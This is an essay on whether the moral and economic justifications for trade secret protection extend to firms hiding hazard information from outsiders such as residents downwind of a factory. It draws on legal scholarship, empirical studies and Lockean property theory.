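# Moral justifications for trade secrets and their limits when outsiders bear the risk

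## What is a trade secret, and what exactly has to be justified?

A trade secret is business information that is valuable because others in the trade do not know it, and that its holder takes reasonable care to keep secret. Common examples are formulas, manufacturing processes, source code and customer lists. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a digest of American judge-made law, traces this protection at least to Roman law, which gave relief against anyone who induced an employee to divulge his master's commercial affairs. English courts developed the modern rules early in the nineteenth century, and American courts soon followed. Nearly every American state now has some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute of 1979, and since 2016 owners have also been able to sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act.

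Lawyers, economists and philosophers have defended trade secret protection as a way to encourage innovation, a form of property, a remedy for unjust enrichment, part of the freedom to run a business, and a way of respecting promises. They mostly had in mind rivals who steal secrets and disloyal employees. Protection is harder to justify when the secret concerns a danger to people who have never dealt with the firm, such as residents downwind of a chemical plant. Whether the usual arguments apply to such secrets depends on what the firm is claiming, because "trade secret protection" can refer to several different claims.

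### The legal definition

Federal law, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), treats almost any business, scientific or technical information as a trade secret if it meets three conditions. People who could profit from the information must not generally know it or be able to discover it easily by proper means. It must have economic value because they do not know it. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

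None of these requirements is very demanding. Secrecy need not be total. A firm can share a secret with its staff and licensees, and two firms that independently discover the same process can each hold it as a secret. *Secrecy and Innovation in Tort Law and Regulation* (Lyndon 1993) cites a case in which design drawings stayed protected even though some 6,000 people had access to them. For value, the American Law Institute requires only an advantage that is "more than trivial", and it counts negative information, such as knowing that a process does not work. Nobody examines or registers a trade secret, and it has no expiry date.

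Until 2016, the federal statute measured secrecy by what "the public" knew. Congress then replaced "the public" with another person who can obtain economic value from the information, so what matters now is whether people who could make money from the secret know it. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, take the phrase "economic value", which also appears in the state statutes, to refer to competition in a marketplace. That is the natural reading, but the wording does not quite compel it, because an outsider, such as a neighbour with a damages claim, could also get money from a disclosure.

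The law forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing someone else's trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery, deceit and espionage. Anyone who takes the secret from the original wrongdoer and has reason to know how he got it is also liable. But the statute expressly permits independent discovery and reverse engineering. A chemist who buys a tin of a rival's paint and works out its composition has not misappropriated the recipe, however carefully the rival guarded it.

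A patent holder can stop everyone from using the invention, including someone who came up with it independently, but has to publish how it works and loses the monopoly after a fixed term. The owner of a trade secret doesn't have to publish anything, and the protection has no fixed term, but the owner has only ever had rights against people who obtained the secret wrongfully or owe a duty to keep it. Kapczynski (2022), in *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, calls the main ways of violating a trade secret "relational" because they consist of breaking a confidence or a promise.

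### Three protections under one name

According to Graves and Katyal, trade secret law dealt with two kinds of dispute for most of its history. Either a company sued a departing employee, sometimes along with the new employer, or it sued a former business partner who had misused what the company had shared. Companies now invoke trade secrecy or commercial confidentiality to keep injury statistics from journalists and environmental compliance records from people who request them from government agencies, and this worries Graves and Katyal. These companies want to keep the information from the public and don't claim that anyone stole it.

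It helps to pull apart what a firm might be asking for.

- **Freedom to stay silent.** The firm has no duty to tell others what it knows.
- **Claim against misappropriation.** The firm can stop or sue those who wrongly take, use or leak the secret.
- **Shield against compelled disclosure.** The firm can resist a government order to reveal the secret, or can demand payment if the government reveals it.

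Suppose a factory makes a weatherproof coating by a process nobody else has worked out. The factory's tests show that the process releases a vapour toxic to people living downwind, who don't know about the danger. May the owners say nothing to the residents? May they sue a rival who bribes a technician for the process notes and the test file? May they refuse if the environmental agency orders them to publish the test results?

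Take the argument that bribery is wrong. It gives the owners an excellent case against the rival. It gives them none against the residents, who have bribed nobody and would merely like to know what they are breathing. It does not help against the agency either, since a lawful order is not a bribe. (The American Law Institute notes in the same spirit that a witness whom the law compels to reveal someone's trade secret in court is not liable for doing so.)

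Or suppose that people generally have no duty to volunteer what they know. Then perhaps the owners may wait until somebody asks, but that is no reason to let them refuse when the agency does. Most people, for example, have to tell the tax office what they earn even though they have no duty to tell their neighbours.

Arguments for the shield are just as narrow. If rivals can read the agency's files, the owners have a reason to want the process notes kept out of them, and maybe to want compensation if the notes get out. These reasons don't bear on whether the residents should be told about the vapour. A firm can also lose one protection without losing the rest. A legislature could make the factory warn the residents without affecting its claim against the rival that used bribery.

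The three protections are logically separate, but in practice they can reinforce one another. Suppose the technician gives the test file to a local doctor for free. If the owners can sue her for that, their claim against misappropriation also protects their silence. Whether they can is unsettled. The American Law Institute thought courts were likely to recognise a privilege to disclose information relevant to public health or safety. Deepa Varadarajan's *Trade Secret Fair Use* (2014), however, says that trade secret law makes no allowance for a departing employee who discloses public health risks.

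The Institute also confined its definition of a trade secret to civil suits for misappropriation. The definition applies to other settings, such as requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act, only by analogy. A firm that shows its test file is a trade secret has therefore shown that it may sue someone who steals the file, but it needs a further argument to keep the file from the public. Lyndon, who examined secrecy about chemical pollution, argued in 1993 that trade secret law does not even purport to entitle firms to withhold information about people's exposure. On her account, the entitlement appeared when lawmakers brought a device for settling disputes between competitors into regulation, where it has very different effects.

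### What the secret is about, and who is in the dark

The factory's process notes are production know-how, information about how to make or do something. Its test file is hazard information, which concerns the existence, size or control of a danger. The two can be quite separate, as a dispute over airbags that Kapczynski mentions shows. Manufacturers argued that regulators had to keep the performance characteristics of their airbags confidential. Those characteristics describe how an airbag behaves rather than how to build one, and they are roughly what a person sitting behind an airbag would want to know. A federal appeals court rejected the manufacturers' argument in 2001.

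The line is often harder to draw because one fact can serve two purposes. Lyndon writes that knowledge of pollution has "two separate personae". It may be worth money as long as few people have it, and it may be what doctors and researchers need to identify a disease. For example, a competitor could use the list of chemicals that a gas company pumps underground to fracture rock as a recipe, while the owner of a nearby well could use it to decide what to test the water for. Landfill records can also serve both purposes. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Ohio held that the source of a landfill's toxic waste, and the time needed to mix the waste to make it less toxic, were trade secrets.

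If negative information counts as a trade secret, then a study showing that a promising compound poisons laboratory animals may well qualify too, since it would save a rival the expense of trying the compound. Graves and Katyal resist this kind of expansion by pointing out that the statutes list examples such as formulas, designs, methods and programs, but nothing resembling accidents, injuries or violations of law. Their argument is persuasive for injury counts and pollution violations, but weaker for toxicity studies, which are plainly "scientific" information that costs money to produce and that competitors might pay for.

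A better way to sort such cases is to ask where the value of the secrecy comes from. The factory's process notes are valuable because rivals cannot copy the coating without them. Its emissions figures might have a little value of that kind, if a chemist could infer something about the process from them. But hiding the figures benefits the owners mostly by keeping residents from suing, complaining or moving away. Graves and Katyal observe that claimants too often treat a wish to avoid reputational harm as an intellectual property right. Avoided liability deserves the same suspicion because, although it is worth money to the firm, it is not a competitive advantage in anything the firm makes.

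The people who do not know the secret also differ. Competitors want the information to profit from it. Customers may be at risk from the product, but they can ask questions, hold out for a lower price or buy elsewhere. Employees get a wage from the firm and have usually promised to keep its secrets, though they may also be the first to fall ill. Outsiders have no contract or other dealings with the firm. The residents downwind cannot bargain over the vapour, and they will not think to ask about it because they do not know it exists. One person can be in several of these positions, as the technician is if she lives downwind.

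### Bone's challenge

The law professor Robert Bone disputed even the claim against misappropriation, which the discussion so far has assumed to be justified. In *A New Look at Trade Secret Law* (1998), he argued that there is no convincing justification for an independent body of trade secret law, and that protection should be reduced mostly to what people have agreed by contract. In *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law* (2014), he reconsidered the argument in light of some fifteen years of replies and stood by it.

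Theft, trespass, fraud and breach of contract, which trade secret law lists as improper means, are already wrongs with their own remedies. We don't need a theory of trade secrets to explain why a burglar who steals a formula did wrong. Bone calls trade secret law "parasitic" in this sense. Where it goes beyond the older wrongs, it needs its own justification, and Bone could not find one. He concluded that judges were working in a "normative vacuum" (quoted in *The Trade Secret-Contract Interface*, a 2018 post on the law blog Written Description) and were using the law as an open-ended licence to police commercial morality.

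The standard example of how far trade secret law goes beyond the older wrongs is *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which the defendant had taken aerial photographs of a DuPont plant under construction. The court held that this was an improper means of discovering DuPont's secrets, whether or not the flight was legal. The economic analysts William Landes and Richard Posner, who maintain that "there is no law of trade secrets", treat the case as a modest extension of trespass. Risch (2007), in *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?*, replies that the photographs would have been lawful if there had been no trade secrets on the site. Risch seems right, but the case shows only that a distinct law of trade secrets exists, and Bone's complaint was that nobody had justified it.

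Defenders have tried to justify trade secret law in several ways. Risch argues chiefly that it reduces spending on self-protection. Owners who can sue need to spend less on locks and guards, and would-be snoops will spend less on getting past them. He describes a client whose development centre in China had fingerprint scanners, filters on outgoing email and almost no internet access. The client took none of these precautions in the United States, where he trusted the courts to enforce his rights. Mark Lemley defends trade secret law as a form of intellectual property that encourages invention. Others stress that a firm with legal protection can more safely share its secrets with employees and licensees.

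Bone answered each of these arguments in 2014, and Written Description reproduces several of his answers. He argued that it is unclear how much incentive trade secrecy adds to what patents and ordinary market rewards already provide, and that it may draw investment away from patentable inventions. Licensing is a poor form of disclosure, because a licensee who learns a secret in confidence cannot teach it to anyone else. And those who argue that trade secret law saves money on locks and guards tend to leave out the costs of detecting misappropriation and litigating over it. This last criticism is a little unfair to Risch, who does discuss both costs. Bone thinks the remaining case is a bet on consequences, since broad protection is desirable only if its social benefits exceed its social costs, and the evidence needed to tell is missing.

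Bone and Risch disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is missing. Bone puts it on the law's defenders. Risch suggests that it may belong on the critics, because courts have decided thousands of trade secret cases and have seen how people actually behave. This argument has some force for disputes between rivals, or between employers and former employees. But a firm's neighbours were not parties to those cases, so even a long run of sensible judgments is very little evidence about what happens when a firm conceals a poison from them.

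Whether or not Bone's challenge succeeds, it does not settle whether owners may withhold information about hazards from third parties. If he is right, the factory still has its contracts, and nothing in his argument obliges the owners to tell the residents anything. If he is wrong, the owners have a sound claim against the rival, but they still need a justification for withholding information from the residents. A general justification of trade secret law would not provide one, so each argument has to be tested on whether it supports withholding this information from these people.

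Contract, the basis Bone prefers, is an easy one to test first. The technician signed an agreement to keep the factory's process secret, which is a good reason for her not to sell the process notes to a rival, but the residents signed no agreement.

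## Does the need to reward innovation justify hiding dangers?

A promise binds only the person who makes it, so owners who want to keep the residents uninformed need a reason that also holds for people who promised nothing. Courts and economists most often cite the need to reward innovation. They argue that if rivals could freely copy a firm's discoveries, firms would do less research, and everyone would be poorer for it, including the residents. Since outsiders share in the benefits of research, this argument could in principle justify a risk that they bear.

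### Copying, sharing and fences

Suppose the factory's owners would have to spend $20m to find the process for their coating. A rival who got hold of the process notes could then make the same coating for little more than the price of the ingredients, so it could charge less than the owners and still make money. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of production, and the owners would never get their $20m back. If they expected this, they wouldn't spend it. Economists call information a public good because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to stop others from using it. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. A legal right to stop the copying gives the owners a period of higher profits, and so a reason to do the research.

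Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, makes this case for trade secrets in particular. The right need not be absolute, since a head start may be enough reward for the owners. Trade secret law also covers things that patents do not, such as customer lists, and it applies immediately, whereas Lemley put the wait for a patent at perhaps four years. Suing is also cheaper. In a 2007 survey he cites, the median cost of taking a large case to trial was $5m per side for patents and $1.75m for trade secrets.

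The philosopher Edwin Hettinger pointed out in *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989) that there is something paradoxical about laws that restrict the use of ideas now so that there will be more ideas to use later. This trade-off can be sensible, depending on how much extra invention the restriction brings about and how much use it prevents. It looks worse for trade secrets than for patents, because the public may never get to read about an invention that is kept secret.

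Lemley thinks trade secret law leads to less secrecy, because without it firms would do more to guard their secrets themselves. In the DuPont case, the court remarked that a temporary roof over the building site would have been enormously expensive. DuPont could leave the roof off because it could sue the photographers. Lemley also cites Robert Sherwood's 1990 study of Mexico and Brazil, where firms could not rely on the courts to protect their secrets. They were reluctant to hand production to outside contractors, even ones who could have done it more efficiently, and they might hire relatives over strangers who would have done a better job.

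The law also eases a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Nobody will pay $1m for an idea without knowing what it is, but once the seller has explained it, the buyer has it for free. If the law forbids the buyer to use what he heard in confidence, the seller can explain the idea more safely. A written agreement could give the same protection, but Lemley notes that venture capitalists and Hollywood executives are notoriously unwilling to sign one before they have read the business plan or script.

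All this sharing takes place inside the trade. Because of trade secret law, licensees, contractors, new employees and prospective buyers get to hear more, and they hear it on condition that they keep it to themselves. The residents downwind are none of these. Arrow's difficulty doesn't arise for them either, since the owners are not trying to sell them the test file. (Owners who offered it to the residents for $1m would remind most people of blackmail.)

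Risch calls the incentive to innovate a "very minor" justification for trade secret law. A firm that can keep a secret will mostly keep it with or without the law, so the law adds little to the reward. In his example, the makers of TurboTax would probably have written their tax software without any trade secret law, as long as they expected people to buy it.

The saving on locks and guards, which Risch thinks matters more, arises because a sensible firm spends on security only until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. It reaches that point sooner if it can recover some of its losses in court. Suppose a secret is worth $10m, and a $200,000 fence would cut the chance of theft from 5% to 2%. The fence prevents $300,000 of expected losses, so the firm builds it. If the firm expected to recover half of any loss by suing, the fence would save it only $150,000, so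 the firm wouldn't build it. Thieves may then succeed more often, as Risch admits, but neither side wastes money trying to outdo the other.

This argument favours publishing hazard information, because once a test file is published, nobody spends money guarding it or bribing a technician for a copy. Risch also reasons that because trade secrets are secret anyway, expanding the rights in them has a "quite limited" effect on the public, and the policy debate is therefore one between companies. That is plausible for the source code of a tax program but not for the vapour, because the residents would shut their windows if they knew about it.

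Risch thinks that making firms disclose what they know would go badly. Letting competitors tour factories would reduce the return on any information that patents and copyright do not cover. Making firms hand over prices and plans would lead them to write less down, or to hide what matters among trivial details. He imagines Coca-Cola putting its formula in a list of the molecular composition of every material in its buildings. But he is discussing a duty to disclose everything a business learns. A duty to tell the neighbours what might hurt them would cover far less, and would often let the firm keep its formula secret. His point about writing less down is harder to dismiss, because a firm that has to publish its test results may decide to run fewer tests.

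### Does stronger protection produce more innovation?

Hettinger's factual question is hard to answer because researchers cannot count secrets. They have mostly studied how things they can count, such as research budgets and patents, change when a legislature or court strengthens trade secret law.

American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in different years, and it strengthened protection more in some states than in others. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, used these differences to study research spending by American companies between 1979 and 1998. The Act was associated with 3.2% more research and development spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. Spending did not change significantly in industrial machinery, or in soaps and cleaners, where companies also have recipes to keep secret. This is probably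 the best evidence for the incentive argument, and it suggests that the effect is real but modest and concentrated in large companies and high-tech industries.

In *Secrecy and Patents*, also from 2017, Png found that the Act was associated with 38.6% fewer patents. States might have passed the Act for reasons related to patenting, so he used their adoption of three other uniform laws from about the same time to help isolate the Act's effect. If both findings are right, companies did a little more research and published much less of it. The loss of disclosure may be greatest for production methods. In *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, Ganglmair and Reimers (2024) found that stronger trade secret protection disproportionately reduces the patenting of processes. Their simulations suggest that this can matter a lot for later inventors, who build on what earlier ones disclose.

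Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, studied a harsher rule, the inevitable disclosure doctrine. It lets a court stop an employee from joining a competitor if he could not do the new job without drawing on his old employer's secrets, even if he does not intend to reveal them. In the best-known case, PepsiCo kept William Redmond, a sports drinks manager, out of a job at Quaker for about five months, although he had never signed a non-compete agreement.

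Contigiani and colleagues found that the doctrine reduced innovation. They measured innovation by counting each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They followed 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003, and compared those in states whose courts had accepted the doctrine with those elsewhere, before and after the change. This difference-in-differences design removes any constant gap between the two groups and any trend they share.

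Contigiani and colleagues accept that part of the fall in patenting came from firms patenting fewer of their inventions, not inventing less. But after looking separately at cases where secrecy is an unlikely substitute for a patent, they concluded that this does not explain the whole fall. They suspect that inventors who cannot easily move to a rival have less reason to show outsiders how good they are. They admit that they cannot test this precisely, and only five states adopted the doctrine during the years they studied, so the result deserves some caution.

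Hussinger (2026), in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*, found that more firms declared trade secrets after the 2016 federal act, especially in research-intensive manufacturing. These firms may not have invented more, since a firm can start declaring information it already had as a trade secret.

Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2025), in *Keeping Invention Confidential*, came closest to studying information about hazards when they examined hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas. Some states require companies to report every ingredient of the fluid they pump underground, except those they can justify as trade secrets, so the researchers could count the wells where a company had withheld an ingredient. In states where protection had been weaker before the 2016 federal Act, the share of wells with at least one secret ingredient rose by 22 percentage points after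 it. Use of secret ingredients that were new to the company also rose, by one percentage point from a base of 0.1%, which is some sign of new invention. Wells with secret ingredients were more productive on average, but the Act did not clearly increase that advantage.

They also looked for signs that companies were using secrecy to hide toxic ingredients, and found little evidence that this had increased. This counts against the most cynical view of trade secrecy, but it does little to help the owner of a nearby water well. He cannot test for an ingredient missing from the list, whether the company left it out to mislead him or a competitor.

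Apart from the fracturing study, this research is about legal claims for misappropriation or employers' power over staff who leave. None of it compares firms that had to reveal dangers with firms that did not. So even if protection against copying did raise drug companies' research by 3%, a duty to warn the neighbours would not necessarily lower anyone's research by 3%, or at all. Nobody has measured that effect, so we can only ask how large it would have to be to justify hiding dangers.

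### A tank beside the river

Suppose the factory plans a new production line that would bring in a profit of $50m, and assume for simplicity that this is the line's whole value to society. The line needs a large tank of a reactive chemical beside the river. The engineers estimate a 1% chance that the tank will fail, and a failure would do $10bn of damage to the town. The firm has assets of $1bn, so it cannot pay for more than that. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is not unusual.

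If the owners say nothing, they expect to make $50m less 1% of $1bn, or $40m. The expected result for society is $50m less 1% of $10bn, a loss of $50m.

If the owners warn the town, it can spend $5m on a flood wall and on moving a railway siding away from the tank, which cuts the chance of disaster to 0.4%. But a useful warning has to name the chemical, and competitors can work out from the name how the coating works. Their copying then costs the firm $15m in profits. This is a transfer, because competitors and their customers gain what the firm loses. The firm's expected gain is $31m, which is $50m minus the $15m and minus 0.4% of $1bn. Society's is $5m, which is $50m minus the $5m of precautions and minus 0.4% of $10bn.

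| | Secrecy | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | +$40m | +$31m |
| Town (after compensation) | −$90m | −$41m |
| Competitors and their customers | 0 | +$15m |
| **Society** | **−$50m** | **+$5m** |

Secrecy leaves the owners $9m better off and society $55m worse off. The incentive argument is that the project would not happen without secrecy, but here the owners would still build the line, since $31m is reason enough. Even if copying were so bad that they gave up, society would be $50m better off with no project than with a secret one. The incentive argument rests on the assumption that the projects saved by secrecy are worth having, but a firm that can hide a danger may profit from projects that are not.

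A defender of secrecy can fairly reply that this leaves out later inventions. If inventors learn that warnings cost them money, some research will not happen. But the loss would have to exceed $55m to change the result. Even if the warning were certain to deter the firm from its next $50m project, society would still be better off. Other firms might also be discouraged, but the duty to warn would affect only firms with dangers to report, and their warnings would have benefits too.

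The general rule is easy to state. Let *p* be the chance of the harm without a warning and *q* the chance with one. Let *H* be the size of the harm, *c* the cost of the precautions, and *D* the value to society of the inventions that disclosure discourages. Then a warning is worth giving when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *c* + *D*.

The firm makes a different comparison. If it would lose *T* to copying and has assets of *A*, it prefers silence when

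*T* > (*p* − *q*) × (whichever is smaller, *H* or *A*).

For the tank, the first comparison is between $60m and $5m plus *D*, and the second is between $15m and $6m. A firm that objects to disclosure will usually talk about *T*, the money it stands to lose, but only *D* matters for everyone else. *D* could be larger than *T*, because inventions often benefit society more than they benefit their inventors, or close to zero, if the firm would have done the research anyway. If the town could take its precautions without learning the chemical's name, *T* and *D* would both be negligible, and the need to reward innovation would be no reason to keep quiet about the danger.

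Secrecy can also be the better choice. Suppose the chemical in the tank would merely strip the paint from parked cars, so that a failure does $10m of damage rather than $10bn. The expected damage is now $100,000. A warning lets the town spend $20,000 to cut the chance of this damage from 1% to 0.4%, for a net saving of $40,000. But the warning still reveals the coating. If the $15m that goes to copiers makes the firm even one percentage point less likely to take on its next $50m project, society loses $500,000 in expectation, more than ten times what the warning saves. The firm could also pay for the cars in full. The incentive argument seems sound here, and a rule that made firms publish production know-how to prevent every trivial risk would be bad.

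Only the owners know which kind of tank they have, and owners of the dangerous kind have a $9m incentive to describe it as the other kind.

### When the firm cannot pay for the harm

A defender of secrecy might say that the law already deals with the dangerous tank, because the town can sue if the tank fails. A firm that has to pay for any damage it causes will take the danger into account, so nobody needs to read its files.

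This would work if the firm could pay the full $10bn. It would then expect to lose $50m on the project if it kept quiet, so it would not go ahead in secret. But if the firm has only $1bn in assets, the owners' expected liability is $10m, whether the tank could cause $1bn of damage or $100bn. Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up dangerous activities. Suppose the owners themselves could cut the risk to 0.4% by fitting an $8m valve. This would save society $60m in expected damage but save the owners only $6m in expected liability, so they would not fit it.

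The owners can also reduce how much they have to lose by putting the tank in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary has assets of $100m and the courts respect the separation, the owners' expected liability falls from $10m to $1m. Requiring insurance would help, but an insurer who doesn't know about the danger cannot price the coverage correctly.

Even a solvent firm pays compensation only if its victims can work out what harmed them. This is easy with a burst tank but much harder with the vapour, which might cause a disease that also has other causes. Lyndon's point that pollution data may be the key to identifying a disease applies to lawsuits as well as medicine. A firm that hides its emissions figures makes people less likely to connect the disease with the factory, so it weakens the liability that would supposedly make its secrecy harmless.

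Copying would still matter if liability worked perfectly. Suppose the owners of the tank could pay for all the harm it caused, and they warned the town. They would expect $50m of profit, less $15m lost to copying and $40m in liability, for a net loss of $5m. They would therefore abandon the project, even though with the warning it would be worth $5m to society. The incentive argument is right about this project, but it supports protecting the owners from copying. If competitors could not copy the coating, or had to pay to do so, the owners would expect to make up to $10m even after warning the town, so they would not need to hide the danger.

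### Would firms stop testing?

A better argument for letting firms withhold bad news about their products is that they might otherwise avoid looking for it. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed this argument in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, forcing firms to reveal what they already know helps because customers can use the information. But firms also choose how much to learn, and they have more reason to test their products if they can advertise good results and withhold bad ones. If they must publish every result, they test less, and the lost knowledge can outweigh the benefit of disclosure.

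Suppose a safety test costs $2m and is equally likely to have a good or bad result. A good result would add $6m to the firm's profits, and a bad one would reduce them by $6m if customers heard about it. If the firm can hide a bad result, it expects to gain $1m by testing. If a disclosure law forces it to publish, it expects to lose $2m, so it doesn't run the test and doesn't find out whether its product is dangerous.

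This is a serious objection to disclosure rules for consumer products, because shoppers who see that one brand advertises a clean result and another doesn't can buy the first. It is weaker when the risk falls on the residents. Few people would pay more for a weatherproof coating because the air near the factory is clean, so the owners have little reason to test the air, whether or not they must disclose the result. The residents also most need the bad results, which the owners would hide, leaving them to hope that the owners quietly fix whatever they find.

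Owners who expected to pay for all the damage might well do that. Polinsky and Shavell find that whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary makes no difference when firms are strictly liable, meaning that they must pay for the harm even if they were not careless. But this finding offers little reassurance to the town beside the tank, because the owners could pay for at most a tenth of the damage.

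The simplest answer to the testing problem is to require firms to test, since a duty to publish cannot discourage tests they have to carry out anyway. But a regulator can only require tests for dangers that somebody has thought of, and a firm that resents the requirement will be somewhat tempted to pick a test that is unlikely to find anything. Finding unsuspected dangers still depends a good deal on firms choosing to look for them, so Polinsky and Shavell's worry remains.

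Toxicity studies are expensive, and if a regulator publishes one, a rival might use it to get a similar product approved without paying for the testing. In *The Trade Secret Status of Health and Safety Testing Information* (1980), Thomas McGarity and Sidney Shapiro proposed releasing the studies and protecting the investment by making rivals pay if they rely on the data. This is a good solution because it separates reading a study from relying on it. A doctor or a neighbour can read the study for free. A rival who wants to use it to win approval has to submit it to the regulator, who can then check whether the rival has paid.

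The scheme does nothing when the rival needs no approval, or seeks approval in a country that doesn't require payment. It also covers only the cost of the tests, not any production know-how that a chemist might infer from them. But the same idea could apply to the tank. If competitors had to pay the owners more than $9m of the $15m they gained from copying, the owners would do better by warning the town than by keeping quiet.

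### Secrecy and learning about toxicity

The tank's owners know about the danger and only have to decide whether to disclose it. But often nobody knows enough yet about the dangers of a toxic substance, and secrecy can prevent anyone from finding out. A researcher can learn little from a single factory's emissions record without comparing it with the medical records of people who live nearby and the records of other factories that use the same chemical.

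In *Secrecy and Access in an Innovation Intensive Economy* (2007), Lyndon argues against secrecy on the ground that the facts needed to study risk are scattered among many firms, doctors and laboratories, and researchers need wide access to them over long periods. Generous exemptions for commercial information let firms "opt out of societal learning", and scientists then have to work around the missing information. One result is duplicated work. In 1993 Lyndon cited a report that rivalry was hindering firms from sharing test data, so laboratories used more animals than necessary.

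Lyndon distinguishes the ordinary commercial motive for secrecy from what she calls "camouflage", the wish to avoid scrutiny. Her examples suggest that camouflage is common. Between 1991 and 1996, under an amnesty from the Environmental Protection Agency, manufacturers submitted 11,000 old, unpublished studies and reports of adverse reactions. In another case, researchers analysed health data that had come out in a lawsuit against IBM, and a court's confidentiality order kept their analysis out of a medical journal.

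The amnesty also bears on Polinsky and Shavell's argument. Firms had produced thousands of studies and reports and kept them to themselves, so the freedom to bury bad results had given the public little benefit from the testing. But an amnesty makes sense only if firms feared a penalty for not having reported earlier, so a duty to disclose had evidently existed on paper and many firms had ignored it. It is therefore hard to tell from this episode how much they would have tested under a duty they took seriously.

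Lyndon would presume that firms have no privilege to conceal health and environmental information, and would allow only narrow exceptions, with a fixed time limit, for new and emerging innovations. She objects to the usual practice of weighing secrecy against disclosure case by case, because it favours the side with the more immediate, concrete and well-financed interest, which is usually the firm. The firm can say what a disclosure will cost it this year, while nobody can yet name the people whom the disclosure would save.

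Under this rule, inventors would need other ways to earn a return on some of their research. In 1993 Lyndon suggested a special registration or patent system for chemicals, and "environmental patents" to reward less polluting technologies. These would target rewards better than secrecy does. A firm that can hide its emissions has little reason to look for a cleaner process, because it earns as much from a dirty one that costs the same to run.

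Defenders of the incentive argument should find the time limit the easiest part of her proposal to accept. Lemley himself says that an inventor needs only enough of a head start to make the research profitable. He mentions breakfast cereal makers who go to great lengths to hide a new recipe to gain a few months alone in the market. A disease caused by a vapour may take twenty years to appear, so by the time doctors most need to know what the factory was releasing, the owners will usually have had their head start and profited from it.

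## If a trade secret is property, may its owner hide a hazard?

If the only aim is to make research profitable, a head start is enough, but an owner may claim more. If the test file belongs to the factory as its delivery vans do, the owners need not show that keeping it secret benefits anyone else, and it remains theirs after they have recovered their investment. On this view, taking the file is wrong even if the taker has a better use for it, just as it would be wrong to take a van for that reason.

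Property also seems the natural basis for protecting trade secrets from compelled disclosure. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and companies have invoked it against laws that would make information about pesticides, cigarettes and AI systems public. The constitutional claim rests on the moral idea that a firm owns what its people have worked to find out.

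### Mixing labour with information

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke supposed that God had given the earth to everyone in common, and asked how one person could come to own part of it. He answered that a man owns himself, and so owns his labour. When he gathers apples in the wood or ploughs an empty field, he mixes that labour with something nobody owned, and the apples or the field become his. Anyone who then takes them gets the benefit of his work without his consent. Locke added that the labourer must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and may not take more than he can use before it spoils.

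The labour argument for property suits trade secrets rather well. A farmer who fences a field leaves less land for others, but the factory's chemists took nothing from anyone when they worked out how to make the coating. A rival who bribes the technician for the process notes is plainly taking the product of the chemists' work. The argument also covers the test file, because collecting air samples, paying a laboratory and interpreting the results took labour just as finding the recipe did. If labour turns information into property, hazard information is property on the same terms as production know-how.

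Hettinger, who pointed out the paradox in restricting ideas to get more of them, had several objections to the labour argument. An inventor whose idea is copied still has the idea, while a man whose apples are stolen goes hungry. He concluded that keeping others from using an idea needs a better justification than keeping them from taking apples. He also objected that the inventor did not do all the work, since every invention depends on what earlier people found out. He compared an inventor who collects the full value of his invention to the last person needed to lift a car taking credit for the whole lift.

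Even an inventor who had done all the work himself would not have created the invention's price, which depends on how many people want it, what else they can buy, and whether the law lets others copy it. Hettinger therefore separated the right to possess and use what one has made from the right to whatever the market will pay for it. The factory's owners could still use their process if the whole town knew how it worked, but they would make less money.

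A defender of Locke can fairly object that this turns him into an economist. By value Locke often meant usefulness for human life, and he admired labour that makes the world better to live in. But this reading doesn't help the owners, because if property exists to make things useful for human life, it is hard to justify keeping secret a document that could prevent people from breathing poison.

Risch has a better reply, at least to the point about sharing. He argues that a trade secret is valuable because it is secret. A process that every competitor knows gives nobody an advantage, so a person who copies it and shares it does leave the inventor with less. Risch finds the idea in *Vickery v. Welch* (1837). A mill owner had agreed to sell his mill together with the exclusive right to his secret process, then claimed he was still free to tell anyone about the process. The Massachusetts court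 disagreed, because a secret that the seller could tell everyone was hardly worth buying.

This is a good answer when the secret is kept from a competitor. But it shows that secrecy is worth money, and Locke's argument works only if the owner's labour produced that worth. The chemists' work produced the recipe, and their rivals' ignorance makes it profitable. Hiding the test file is profitable because the residents would otherwise sue or move away, and nobody at the factory worked to produce the residents' ignorance. Risch himself concedes that the labour theory supports some protection for secrets but cannot justify any particular bundle of rights. The theory may well justify suing the rival without justifying a refusal to tell the residents about the vapour.

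### Have the owners left enough and as good?

Locke thought that a man who fenced land harmed no one as long as others could find equally good land nearby. Risch applies this to trade secrets. One firm's discovery must not stop others from making the same discovery, so the owner of a secret may not exclude people who develop it independently. And once the secret is generally known, even through somebody's wrongdoing, everyone else should be free to use it. Trade secret law mostly follows these limits, so as far as rivals are concerned it passes Locke's test more easily than patent law does.

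The test gives a less obvious result for the residents. Robert Nozick, who revived Locke's condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), read it as forbidding appropriations that make others worse off than they would otherwise have been. In his example, a medical researcher who synthesises a new drug and refuses to sell it except on his own terms deprives nobody, because without him there would be no drug. The factory's owners could say the same about their test file. If they had never tested the air, the residents would know as little as they do now.

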